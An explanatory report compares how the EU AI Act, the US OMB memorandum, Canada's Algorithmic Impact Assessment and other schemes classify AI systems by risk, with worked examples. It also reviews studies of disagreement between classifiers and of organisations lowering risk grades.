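The Act has no separate test of how dangerous a system is. A provider that meets one condition does not have to show that no risk remains, but arguing that a system is harmless is not enough for an exemption if the provider meets none of the conditions. However, the Commission reads the conditions narrowly, in light of the Act's requirement that an exempt system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

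Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. The person profiled does not have to be the person the decision is about. In one of the Commission's examples, a system evaluates recruiters' personal characteristics while looking for unusual patterns in hiring decisions. Because it profiles the recruiters, the provider cannot use the exception.

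Providers decide for themselves whether an exception applies. They must document their reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. The July 2026 amendments shortened the registration entry but kept both duties. National authorities can ask for the assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

### The dates and the draft guidelines

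The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products under Article 6(1).

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards on how providers should comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

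Some deployers will have duties of their own from December 2027. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is consulting until 15 January 2027 on a template for the fundamental rights assessment that certain deployers of Annex III systems must complete before they start using them. Once the template is final, those deployers will have to use it and notify the authorities of the results.

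The classification guidelines are also unfinished. The European Commission published a draft on 19 May 2026 and consulted on it until 23 July. Its page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* still lists the draft as awaiting adoption. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

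Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy expects national authorities to start from them, so a provider that departs from them will need to explain why. For now, assessors should record that they relied on the May draft and recheck any borderline grade when the final version replaces it.

### The US federal memorandum

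The White House Office of Management and Budget set rules for federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025). The memorandum defines a use as "high-impact" when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This includes effects on civil rights, health, critical infrastructure, and access to credit, jobs or government services.

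The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. These uses include controlling safety-critical functions in dams and power grids, diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, deciding claims for federal benefits, and screening, promoting or dismissing federal employees. High-impact uses require testing before launch, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, trained operators, human oversight and a way for affected people to appeal. Some limited pilots are exempt.

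An agency can rebut the presumption. A responsible official who concludes that a listed use does not meet the general definition must document this in writing for the agency's chief AI officer. The official has to show either that the output carries too little weight to be a principal basis for the decision or that the decision has no significant effect. It is not enough that a person makes the final decision, because a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. Agencies make these judgements themselves, so two agencies can classify similar tools differently.

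"Principal basis" is a more demanding test than the European one. For the Commission, a recruitment tool evaluates candidates if it "appreciably influences" the decision-making process. Suppose a panel weighs an interview, a written exercise, references, past experience and an AI score about equally. The score would probably make the tool high-risk in Europe, but a US official could reasonably argue that it was not a principal basis for the decision. The presumed categories limit the effect of this difference, because the official would have to make that argument in writing.

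### South Korea and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, combines a list with a test of harm. To count as "high-impact", an AI system must operate in a listed field and be capable of significantly affecting or endangering people's lives, safety or basic rights. The fields include energy, drinking water, healthcare, transport, hiring, lending, public services and the assessment of school pupils, and the government can add others by decree. Businesses must check in advance whether their systems qualify. They can ask the science ministry to confirm, which is useful when the harm test is open to interpretation.

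Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, classified systems by the decisions they influenced. As enacted, it treated a system as high-risk if it made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in making one. These decisions concerned access to, or the terms of, education, employment, lending, essential government services, healthcare, housing, insurance or legal services. Like the European Act, the law excluded narrow procedural tasks. In August 2025 the legislature postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026 to allow time for changes. The 2024 wording illustrates the method but may not reflect what Colorado currently requires.

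### One tool under two schemes

Suppose a company sells a tool that scores job applications from 0 to 100 against the job description. An employer receives 900 applications for one post, and its recruiters open only the 30 with the highest scores.

In Europe, a tool that learned to score job applicants from past hiring decisions is an AI system, and it is classified as high-risk. Article 5 does not prohibit it, although adding a feature that reads applicants' emotions from interview videos would raise the question of whether the workplace ban on emotion recognition applies. Article 6(1) does not apply because the tool is not a safety component, but Annex III covers systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The European Commission gives an almost identical ranking tool as an example of a high-risk system. The classification holds even though recruiters can override the scores.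 None of the exceptions applies, because scoring applicants is neither a procedural nor a preparatory task, and evaluating their suitability from personal data is profiling, which rules out the exceptions in any case.

M-25-21 would apply only if the employer were a federal agency. Its list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes screening applicants for federal jobs, so the agency would have to treat the tool as high-impact or rebut the presumption. A rebuttal would be difficult because nobody opened 870 of the applications, which left the score as the only basis for rejecting them. The agency would have a stronger case if its staff assessed all 900 applications before seeing any scores.

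Suppose the company sells a simpler tool that only flags duplicate applications. Because the tool still processes job applications, the careful course in Europe is to assume that Annex III covers it and then look for an exception. The Act's preamble lists detecting duplicates as a narrow procedural task. Comparing names, email addresses and files does not evaluate anyone, so the tool does not profile applicants. The provider can document this, register the tool and treat it as exempt.

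That result depends on the tool marking duplicates without removing them. The Commission's visa example covers exact duplicates and excludes systems that filter out or hide documents. Twin sisters with the same surname, date of birth and address might apply for the same job. A recruiter can see the mistake if the tool only marks one application as a duplicate, but if the tool deletes it, one sister is rejected before anyone has considered her. A tool that keeps the "stronger" of two versions is also evaluating applications.

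The employer cannot get the lower grade by switching off the ranking feature. As long as the provider sells the product for ranking applicants, ranking remains part of its intended purpose. The duplicate checker needs to be a separate product, or at least separable, and its output must not feed the ranking.

A US agency could probably rebut the presumption for the version that marks duplicates, since no decision about a candidate depends on the mark. It would struggle to rebut it for the version that deletes them, because a wrong deletion ends someone's application.

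### Strengths and weaknesses of lists

The main strength of a list is predictability. A company can learn before writing any code that a system for ranking job applicants will be high-risk, and a buyer or regulator can check the same list. The classification is also hard to dispute. A manager who wants a lower risk grade cannot get one by adjusting a few scores, and has to claim that the tool does something other than what its sales materials describe.

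Borderline cases are less predictable. In the Commission's draft, a system that organises CVs in a database for recruiters to search is exempt, while one that uses the recruiter's criteria to search CV databases and websites and produce a shortlist is high-risk. Yet a recruiter who searches the database for "nurse, five years' experience" also ends up with a shortlist. The draft also calls the database a narrow procedural task but cites the exception for preparatory tasks. A provider whose product falls between these two examples could defend either grade.

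Lists also miss uses that their writers did not foresee. AI companions can affect the mental health of people who confide in them for months, but companionship is not a listed use. A companion that reads a user's emotions from their face or typing rhythm could count as emotion recognition under the biometrics heading, but one that uses only the content of messages probably would not. The Commission cannot easily fill the gap, because it can add uses only within the eight existing areas. In November 2026, according to Uuk, the forum that advises on the Act was still discussing whether to take up AI companions or agents as a topic.

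The list also largely leaves out reach, so a tool that screens fifty applicants is in the same tier as one that screens five million. If each wrongly rejects 2% of its applicants, the first harms one person and the second 100,000. The Article 6(3) exceptions do not depend on the number of people affected either. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, partly because of their reach, but this does not change the system's tier. Smaller companies get simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines, but a company with twenty employees can still sell a tool that ranks millions of applicants.

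Defenders of lists have a good answer to part of this criticism. A wrongly rejected applicant loses the same job whether the tool ranked fifty people or five million, so a deployment should not get a lower tier merely for being small. Providers also have to classify a system before anyone knows how widely customers will use it. If the tier depended on sales, a company might discover after a successful year that it should have designed the system with different records and controls.

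They can also point out that lawmakers do update the lists. The Act provides for yearly reviews, and the ban on AI-generated intimate images shows that lawmakers can move faster than critics suggest. According to Cuatrecasas, the ban was not in the Commission's proposal of November 2025, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added it in March 2026. It applied by December. But the ban required an amending law, which passed after the apps were in wide use, and a subtler harm might not have produced the same political agreement.

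The argument about individual applicants justifies a minimum level of protection for everyone affected by a listed use, but it doesn't justify exempting a tool that ranks five million people from extra checks. An organisation can therefore treat the listed tier as a minimum, record the expected reach next to it, and add scrutiny for very large deployments and for serious uses that the list omits.

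## Classifying by a scored questionnaire

A scored questionnaire covers one project in detail. Each answer earns points, and the total sets the project's tier. This method can therefore grade a use that no lawmaker thought of, and it can separate two systems that a list would put in the same tier because they have the same use. The main example is Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, which federal departments must complete and publish. Other organisations can use it too, because it is free online under an open-source licence.

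### How the Canadian score works

As of May 2026, the questionnaire has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat divides into six areas:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Example of what it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Whether the programme serves disadvantaged groups |
| System | 9 | 17 | Who developed the system |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it keeps learning during use |
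| Decision | 1 | 8 | The subject, such as social assistance |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and income |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Use of personal information |

Officials set the points for each question by judging its importance relative to the others, according to Kaye (2024) in *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*. In the current version, the data a system uses can contribute slightly more points than the effects of its decisions.

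The department divides the project's points by 169. A result of 0–25% is Level I, 26–50% is Level II, 51–75% is Level III and 76–100% is Level IV.

Another 41 questions cover mitigation, such as consultation, audit trails and appeals, and are worth up to 77 points. A project that earns at least 80% of these points gets 15% off its raw risk score. Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, it needs 62 points. For a project with a raw score of 90, the arithmetic is:

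- **With 60 mitigation points:** no deduction, so 90 ÷ 169 = 53%, which is Level III.
- **With 62 mitigation points:** 90 × 0.85 = 76.5, and 76.5 ÷ 169 = 45%, which is Level II.

A project with 61 mitigation points gets no deduction, and any score from 62 to the maximum of 77 earns the same credit. The deduction lowers a project's level only if its raw score is not far above a cut-off. For example, to drop from Level III to Level II, a project needs a raw score between about 87 and 99.

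A few mitigation points can decide whether a system's score is reduced, as in two published assessments from an earlier version, when the mitigation maximum was 46. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers an AI assistant for staff who work through a backlog of pay problems. The assistant received 37 mitigation points, just above the threshold of 36.8, so its score fell from 54 to 46. A system assessed by the immigration department, IRCC (2023), received 35 points, apparently on the same scale, and its score stayed at 52. Both systems were at Level II, and the deduction didn't change the assistant's level.

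### What each level requires

The levels matter because of the duties attached to them. The 2023 text of the directive from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat includes these:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least two experts | At least two experts |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published details of the system | Notice and published details of the system |
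| Explanation | General description | Explanation to each client refused a benefit or service | As Level II | As Level II |
| Final decision | May be automated | May be automated | A person must make it | A person must make it |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |

Departments can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. Levels III and IV also require senior approval and a plan for keeping the service running if the system fails.

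In the worked example, two more mitigation points would remove the requirement for a person to make the final decision. Those points could come from better record-keeping, which helps people investigate a wrongful refusal but does not prevent one.

The deduction is part of calculating a project's level, and the resulting level determines the required measures. The deduction is therefore consistent with the Secretariat's statement that carrying out those measures does not alter the level. If a department trains its staff and consults two experts for a Level III project, the project stays at Level III until the department completes a new assessment with updated information.

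At that point, however, some of the required measures can count towards the deduction. For example, the directive requires projects at Level II and above to complete a Gender-based Analysis Plus, which examines effects by gender and other characteristics such as age and disability. The mitigation section has a question about whether the department has done such an analysis of the data. A measure that a department adopted because of its level could therefore help lower that level next time.

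Promised mitigations can also count. In the 2025 revision, many mitigation questions have separate versions for the design and implementation phases (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 2025). Teams say what they will do in the first version and what they have done in the second. If someone compares the two assessments, the second, completed before launch, should reveal any broken promises.

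### The Employment Insurance tool

One system scored this way helps process Canada's federal unemployment benefits. When new information arrives about an Employment Insurance claim, the department may have to recalculate the benefit. According to Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, this has produced about 300,000 work items a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained a model to predict whether each recalculation would raise the benefit rate, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the cases with no predicted change and assign the others to officers. Staff check a random sample of the closed cases, and an officer does the recalculation if a claimant enquires.

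The tool received a raw score of 30. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat then used a 126-point scale, so the result was 23.8%, or Level I. The points came mostly from technical matters:

- Questions about data produced 18 points, including four because the tool connects to other IT systems.
- Questions about the type of automation and the decision's effects produced nine. The answers on rights, dignity, health and income were all "little to no impact" and earned one point each.
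- The other three points came from the subject of the decision and the consequences of not using the tool.

The department answered "No" when asked whether the clients were particularly vulnerable, which is surprising for a benefit paid to people who have lost their jobs. The pay assistant's assessors answered "Yes" for a project serving public servants with pay problems, which added three points to its score. Three more points would have given the Employment Insurance tool 33 out of 126, or 26.2%, and put it at Level II. The department would then have needed an expert review and a public notice.

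The number of claims didn't affect the score. The figure of 300,000 appears only in the project description, and none of the scored questions concerns the number of people affected, so the score would have been the same for 200 cases as for 200,000. Suppose the tool closed 200,000 cases in a year and 10% of them should have led to a change. That would leave 20,000 claims with the wrong benefit rate. If half of those claimants were each underpaid by $900, the average loss that Employment and Social Development Canada estimated in an earlier assessment, they would lose $9 million in total.

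The department also states that the model identifies unchanged claims at a rate of 90%. This could mean that 90% of the cases it marks as unchanged really are unchanged, or that it finds 90% of all unchanged cases. Only the first would let us work out how many closures are wrong. The earlier assessment put the probability of a change at about 10%. If that applied to all the cases, a rule that marked every case "no change" would also be right 90% of the time.

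That earlier assessment put the same project at Level II with only 27 points. The Open Government Portal released it in June 2023 and its successor in April 2024. The later version had more points but a lower level, so the maximum score must have been lower in 2023 if the percentage cut-offs were the same. The department also changed its answer from "Yes" to "No" on whether the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation. A "Yes" was worth three points and would have kept the tool at Level II.

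Meanwhile, use of the model had grown. In 2023 it was a one-off way to clear old claims, and by July it had helped complete more than 40,000 of them, according to Employment and Social Development Canada's *Reducing Employment Insurance Backlog* (2023). By April 2024 the department planned to keep using it for years. The one-off version had gone through peer review, but the continuing version, at Level I, didn't need peer review.

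### The number of people and the unknown answers

The 2025 revision filled part of this gap by adding a question on what proportion of clients the system will apply to, with options from "0 to 25%" to "100%". But a system that handles all 300 applications for a rare permit would fall in the top band, while one that handles a fifth of five million benefit claims would fall in the bottom band. The questionnaire still has no question on how many people are affected, although the Secretariat treats high volumes and large numbers of clients as reasons to update an assessment more often.

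The revision also dropped the question about whether the decisions had very high stakes, and replaced the one on vulnerable clients with one on whether the programme serves "equity denied groups". The second change probably helps, because it is harder to deny that a national benefit programme serves disabled people than that its clients are "particularly vulnerable".

Another problem is that the Secretariat tells teams to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This lowers the first classification, because departments complete it at the start of the design phase, when they know least. Suppose a project has 80 points from the answers its team knows, and four unknown answers that would each add three points. It would start at 47%, or Level II, although its full score of 92 would be 54%, or Level III. The second assessment may catch the mistake, but by then the team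 may have built a system with no role for a human decision-maker.

In New Zealand, by contrast, agencies using data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Impact Assessment toolkit* first complete a short threshold form, and a single "Yes" or "Unsure" sends them to the full questionnaire. Canadian departments could get a similar effect by scoring a project twice, once with the lowest-scoring option for each unknown answer and once with the highest. If the two scores fall in different levels, the team should plan for the higher level until it has the missing facts.

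### Problems with adding points

Adding points allows several minor answers to outweigh a serious one. In the version used for the Employment Insurance tool, raising an effect from "little to no impact" to "moderate impact" added one point, while the connection to other IT systems added four. Whether the press was watching the project also affected the score more than whether claimants could lose a moderate amount of money. If the department had decided that claimants could suffer such a loss, the tool would have scored 31 and stayed at Level I.

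Because cut-offs determine a project's level, a few points near a boundary can change its duties considerably, even though projects with 44 and 84 points have the same level on the current scale. Car makers face the same problem when they add up scores for severity, exposure and controllability to set safety requirements. Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that a slightly lower score in a borderline case can halve the development effort. Teams near a boundary therefore have a strong incentive to reconsider their answers, especially in ways that lower the score.

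The sums also treat ranks as quantities. "Little", "moderate", "high" and "very high" form an ordinal scale, which ranks impacts but doesn't measure how much worse one is than another. Suppose system A has one very high impact and one little impact, and system B has two high impacts. If the labels are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, A scores 5 and B scores 6, so B ranks as worse. If they are worth 1, 2, 4 and 8, A scores 9 and B scores 8, so A ranks as worse. Both sets of points keep the labels in the right order. Choosing between them means deciding how much worse each level is than the one below it, and readers can't see that decision from the total alone.

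The best-known criticism of this kind of grading concerns risk matrices, grids that combine a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, which Cox called range compression, and can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one.

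One of Cox's examples, which Krisper retells, compares a fuel leak that spills one ounce five times an hour with one that spills ten pounds once a week. Under an older edition of the US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the first would rank as medium risk because each spill is negligible, and the second as high risk. Yet the first loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. An AI system that makes a small error in millions of cases could be underrated in the same way.

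Matrices do worst when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that common failures are mild and severe ones are rare. The hazards then tend to fall in the middle of the grid, where the ratings separate them poorly, and Cox showed that the resulting decisions can be worse than random. He accepted, in a passage quoted by Wolters Kluwer, that matrices can be very useful when the correlation is positive, but added that negative correlation may be common in practice. AI failures often follow this negative pattern. For example, a benefits tool may make many errors of a few dollars and, very occasionally, cut off someone's entire income.

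Not all of this applies to Canada's score, which is a sum of many answers rather than a grid. The eight2late blog post *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) extends the point about range compression to scoring methods in general, and adds that people understand the same labels differently. But Cox judges a ranking by the size of the risk, which takes frequency into account. A scheme that grades stakes deliberately leaves frequency out, so ranking a rare but fatal failure above a common and trivial one isn't necessarily a mistake.

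Krisper proposes replacing the labels with estimated ranges in real units, simulating many possible outcomes and calculating how likely each size of loss is. That suits fuel leaks, and it could suit underpaid benefits, since the department already had a figure for the average loss. It works less well for discrimination or loss of dignity, which have no agreed unit, and for new systems with no record of failures. Krisper acknowledges that the method can also leave out an important factor.

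Other schemes for AI use fewer variables. HUDERIA lets organisations decide how to combine severity with probability, so Cox's criticism applies to those that choose a matrix. The computer scientists Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig proposed a matrix whose axes are how much harm a system could do and how far people depend on its decision. Assessors using it don't have to guess the probability of failure, but they still have to fit very different harms into a few boxes.

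### Floors, vetoes and published answers

A scoring scheme can cover many factors and still protect against the worst errors. One way is to set floors, so that certain answers guarantee a minimum level whatever the total score. For example, any answer of "very high impact" on health or income could put a project at Level III or above. Another way is to include veto questions, as New Zealand's threshold form does, so that a single answer can rule out the easier route.

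The Canadian government already uses an override in another questionnaire, the *Project Complexity and Risk Assessment Tool*. If a project gets the top score on all three of money, scope and time, it gets the top score on every question in that section, so low scores on the other questions can't offset those three.

A floor lets a single answer raise the level, so teams have more reason to understate that answer than any other. "Very high impact" is also vague enough that a team can avoid choosing it without lying. A floor based on a fact, such as whether the decision can stop someone's main income, would be harder to evade.

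Publishing the answers helps with this, because outsiders can see which ones a department chose and recalculate the score. Kaye reports that Canadian departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024, nearly half of them for systems at the immigration department. Kaye describes these assessments as the main public source of information on those systems for Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who has criticised the assessment process. An analysis published with one assessment showed that travel history and country of origin affected how a tool categorised applicants.

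Publication doesn't guarantee that anyone qualified will check the answers. Departments assess themselves, and they don't have to work with the Secretariat's team. Expert review is compulsory only from Level II upwards, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. If a department wrongly scores a project at Level I, the project avoids the review most likely to find the mistake. Checking a random sample of Level I assessments would address this problem with modest effort.

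### Choosing between a list and a score

A list works best when the sensitive uses are already known and outsiders need to predict or check the tier, as they usually do under a law. A company could not easily plan around a tier that depended on 65 answers and changed with each new version of the questionnaire.

A score is more useful inside an organisation with many different systems and too few reviewers. It can help the organisation decide which systems to examine first, and answering the questionnaire may reveal problems that nobody had considered, such as biased training data. The individual answers are more useful than the total for finding such problems, so reviewers should read them even when the total is low.

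For most organisations, the best choice is to combine a score with a list that sets a minimum tier for each type of use. The score can raise a system's tier or be used to decide which systems get the closest review, but it can't lower the tier below the listed minimum. Under this scheme, the Employment Insurance tool would have kept at least the minimum tier for benefit decisions, however the department described its clients. The score could also have reflected the 300,000 cases a year, if the questionnaire included a question on the number of people affected.

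## How often classifications differ, and how grades are lowered

Lists and questionnaires both depend on the people who describe the system and answer the questions. Those people can honestly disagree, and they often work for the organisation that must carry out the duties that come with the grade. Researchers have measured this disagreement directly, mostly using the European Union's AI Act. The evidence on self-interest is less direct and comes mainly from public records in the United States.

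### Studies under the draft AI Act

The earliest studies used drafts of the Act, so they are better evidence of how people disagree than of how many systems are high-risk today. Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, took 760 entries from a public database of German AI projects and removed those too vague to classify. Two computer scientists and a legal scholar then graded the rest separately. All three agreed at once on 311 of the 514 systems they eventually managed to grade, or 60.5%. Random answers in the same proportions would have produced full agreement 26% of the time, so we can express the result as a share of the distance between chance and perfect agreement:

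(60.5 − 26) ÷ (100 − 26) = 47%

Agreement stayed about the same as the raters gained experience, but they settled the other 203 systems through discussion, usually after finding that a computer scientist had misread the law or the lawyer had misunderstood the technology. They could not settle a further 21. Eight of those depended on the meaning of "safety component", including a hearing aid that uses AI to reduce noise. If the AI fails, the wearer may hear very badly, but the raters could not tell whether reducing noise was a safety function or just what the product does.

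In the same year appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in industry, graded 106 company systems for *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023). It classed 18% as high-risk, 42% as low-risk and 40% as unclear, and found one system that might be prohibited. The true high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The 40% measures how often one method failed to produce an answer, not whether separate raters agree.

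*Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (Hanif, Constantino and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a clearer procedure reduces disagreement. Its 16 participants, seven of whom had a legal background, each classified four systems using only the draft law and four using a decision tree. On obvious cases, which the draft itself mentioned, they gave 21 correct answers out of 32 (65.6%) with the draft alone and 23 out of 32 (71.9%) with the tree. This difference could easily be chance.

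The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Values below 0.67 are too low even for tentative conclusions. The tree raised alpha from 0.32 to 0.44 on the obvious cases but lowered it from 0.23 to 0.09 on the harder ones. One hard case was a system that detects a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to push the driver to keep going. Some participants considered it a prohibited distortion of behaviour, and others considered it a high-risk workplace tool. The tree may have failed here because its first question, whether the system could significantly harm fundamental rights and EU values, was one of the main things participants disagreed about.

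### Studies under the adopted Act

The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* is the largest study of the adopted law and covers 628 German start-ups. The institute collected descriptions of their products from the web, had five language models vote on a tier for each use, and asked two reviewers to check the results. It graded each start-up by its riskiest use. The reviewers could not classify 69 start-ups, often because the tier depended on where customers would use the product. Of the remaining 559, 142 (25.4%) were high-risk. The share among all 628 would be between 23% and 34%, depending on how many of the 69 were high-risk. These shares may be too high because the study did not account for the Article 6(3) exceptions.

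The models' majority vote matched the final label for 501 of the 559 start-ups, or 89.6%. In 55 of the 58 mismatches, the reviewers lowered the models' high-risk label. They never moved a start-up into the high-risk tier. The models may have caught every high-risk start-up, but the reviewers saw the models' label before deciding and may have accepted labels they would not have chosen themselves. The institute doesn't report how often the two reviewers agreed, so the 89.6% is weak evidence of how consistently people classify start-ups.

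In *Self-Service or Not?* (2025), Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, of the Technical University of Munich and Siemens, studied employees grading their own systems at a company with more than 100,000 staff. Of the 78 participants, 11 used a web-based questionnaire under observation and 67 used it alone. Twenty-one of those 67 had difficulty with particular questions. Nine named the question of whether EU product law requires an outside body to assess the product, which takes detailed knowledge of up to 20 other laws to answer.

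The observers saw several participants misread a term and reach the wrong tier. Some answered the question about prohibited practices by imagining how someone might misuse the system, although the question was about its intended use. This mistake makes the grade too high, so errors don't always benefit the person who makes them. The study does not report an error rate.

In the most recent study, *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026), five AI ethics experts graded the same two open-source systems. All five graded a tool that ranks CVs as high-risk. For a tool that analyses medical scans and also predicts body statistics, three chose high-risk, one chose prohibited and one could not tell. The researchers picked the scan tool because its grade was contestable, so the result can't show how common such splits are,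 but it fits the earlier pattern of people agreeing more on textbook cases than on unusual ones.

None of these studies compared companies' own grades with those of independent reviewers on a random sample of live systems, so the error rate of self-classification under the Act is unknown. Reviewers who agree on a system's tier may still disagree about whether it complies with the Act. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three legal experts read each excerpt of technical documentation and reached only moderate agreement on compliance.

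### When the organisation with the duties sets the grade

Unclear cases let an organisation choose between classifications without lying. In appliedAI's 2023 sample, classifying every unclear system as high-risk, rather than none of them, would have more than tripled the high-risk share. appliedAI expected companies to choose the higher tier when in doubt, to avoid legal risk. US federal agencies grade their own systems and publish the results, which allows a partial test of that expectation.

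The federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI. Agencies labelled 445 of them high-impact, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register rebuilt from the government's own data file. Agencies judged that another 110 were not high-impact, although they were of a kind that must be presumed to be. That is about one for every four uses labelled high-impact. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* also gives the totals of 3,611 and 445, and FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* confirms the 110.

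Agencies apply the high-impact label at very different rates. The Department of Veterans Affairs marked 215 of its 367 AI uses as high-impact, while the Department of Health and Human Services marked two of its 447. Their work differs, but both deal heavily with health, so the work alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. NASA marked one of its 425 uses and told FedScoop that most of them were still in research.

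Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) tracked individual uses by matching more than 1,000 entries in the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Of those with the top risk label in 2024, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it, nine of them law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Eight uses gained the label.

In 2024 the label covered AI that significantly influenced an outcome, and in 2025 it covered only AI that was a principal basis for one. A narrower rule should produce more downgrades even if every official is honest, so four downgrades for every upgrade doesn't by itself show self-interest. Officials cited the new wording for more than half of the downgrades. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who helped write the earlier policy, told FedScoop that the new wording could confuse some officials and give others a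 loophole. She thought it would be easier to determine whether the AI was part of the decision-making process at all.

### The deadline of 3 April 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the required safeguards in place for high-impact uses or stop using them. An agency could meet the deadline by finishing the work, obtaining a waiver, withdrawing the system or deciding that it was not high-impact after all. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what agencies did, based on their inventories and on questions to 28 of them:

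- The Department of Energy changed two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, from high-impact to not high-impact. It did not respond to questions.
- The Environmental Protection Agency made the same change to an AI-powered records system. Its one remaining deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements.
- The Department of Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact uses back to the pre-deployment stage or retired them, and filled in the safeguard fields for the 90 still deployed.
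- The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had posted no updated inventory when FedScoop published its report.

The withdrawals at Veterans Affairs may be the rule working as intended, if staff really stopped using the systems. The Energy Department's change also seems defensible, since a general office assistant is rarely a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But the assistant could be used to summarise a disciplinary file, and the public record does not show whether the department checked for such uses or why it originally chose the higher label.

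Lowering the grade can also make a use less visible. The White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (OMB, 2026) lets agencies certify certain uses of off-the-shelf products without listing each one, but requires them to list every high-impact use individually.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, publish a summary and notify candidates. The rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in the decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides the others. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet this test, and an employer that decides its tool is outside the law doesn't have to tell anyone.

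In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents at 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that their tool was not covered. Because an outsider can't tell which, Wright and colleagues did not treat a missing report as proof of a violation.

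The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department had also relied heavily on complaints, although applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they do not know exists. It received only two complaints in two years.

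### Telling correction, ambiguity and avoidance apart

A lowered grade can have an innocent explanation. An honest correction fixes a mistake of fact or follows a real change in the system. In an ambiguous case, the facts are clear but the rule supports more than one answer. Avoidance means choosing the lower grade to escape the duties. The same memo, with the words "not a principal basis", could accompany any of them, so an assessor needs other evidence:

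| Evidence | Honest correction | Ambiguity | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed before the grade did | A fact about the system or its use | The reading of the rule | The description, but not the use |
| Other systems with the same features | Their grades change too | Their grades vary between teams | Only those with costly duties move down |
| Reviewers who grade the file without seeing either grade | Mostly choose the new grade | Split | Mostly choose the old grade |

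The blind regrading in the last row is the most useful of these because it doesn't require anyone to prove a motive. Suppose an auditor mixes 20 recently downgraded files with 20 whose grade did not change. If reviewers restore the old grade in 15 of the downgraded files but dispute only three of the others, unclear rules alone are unlikely to explain the difference. If the reviewers disagree with each other equally often about both groups, the rule needs rewriting. Reviewers need to see both the system's description and how people use it, or they may repeat a mistake in the file.

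A downgrade's timing is weaker evidence, even if it comes a week before a deadline, because deadlines also make people read old files properly for the first time. A downgrade deserves more attention if safeguards are removed as soon as the grade falls.

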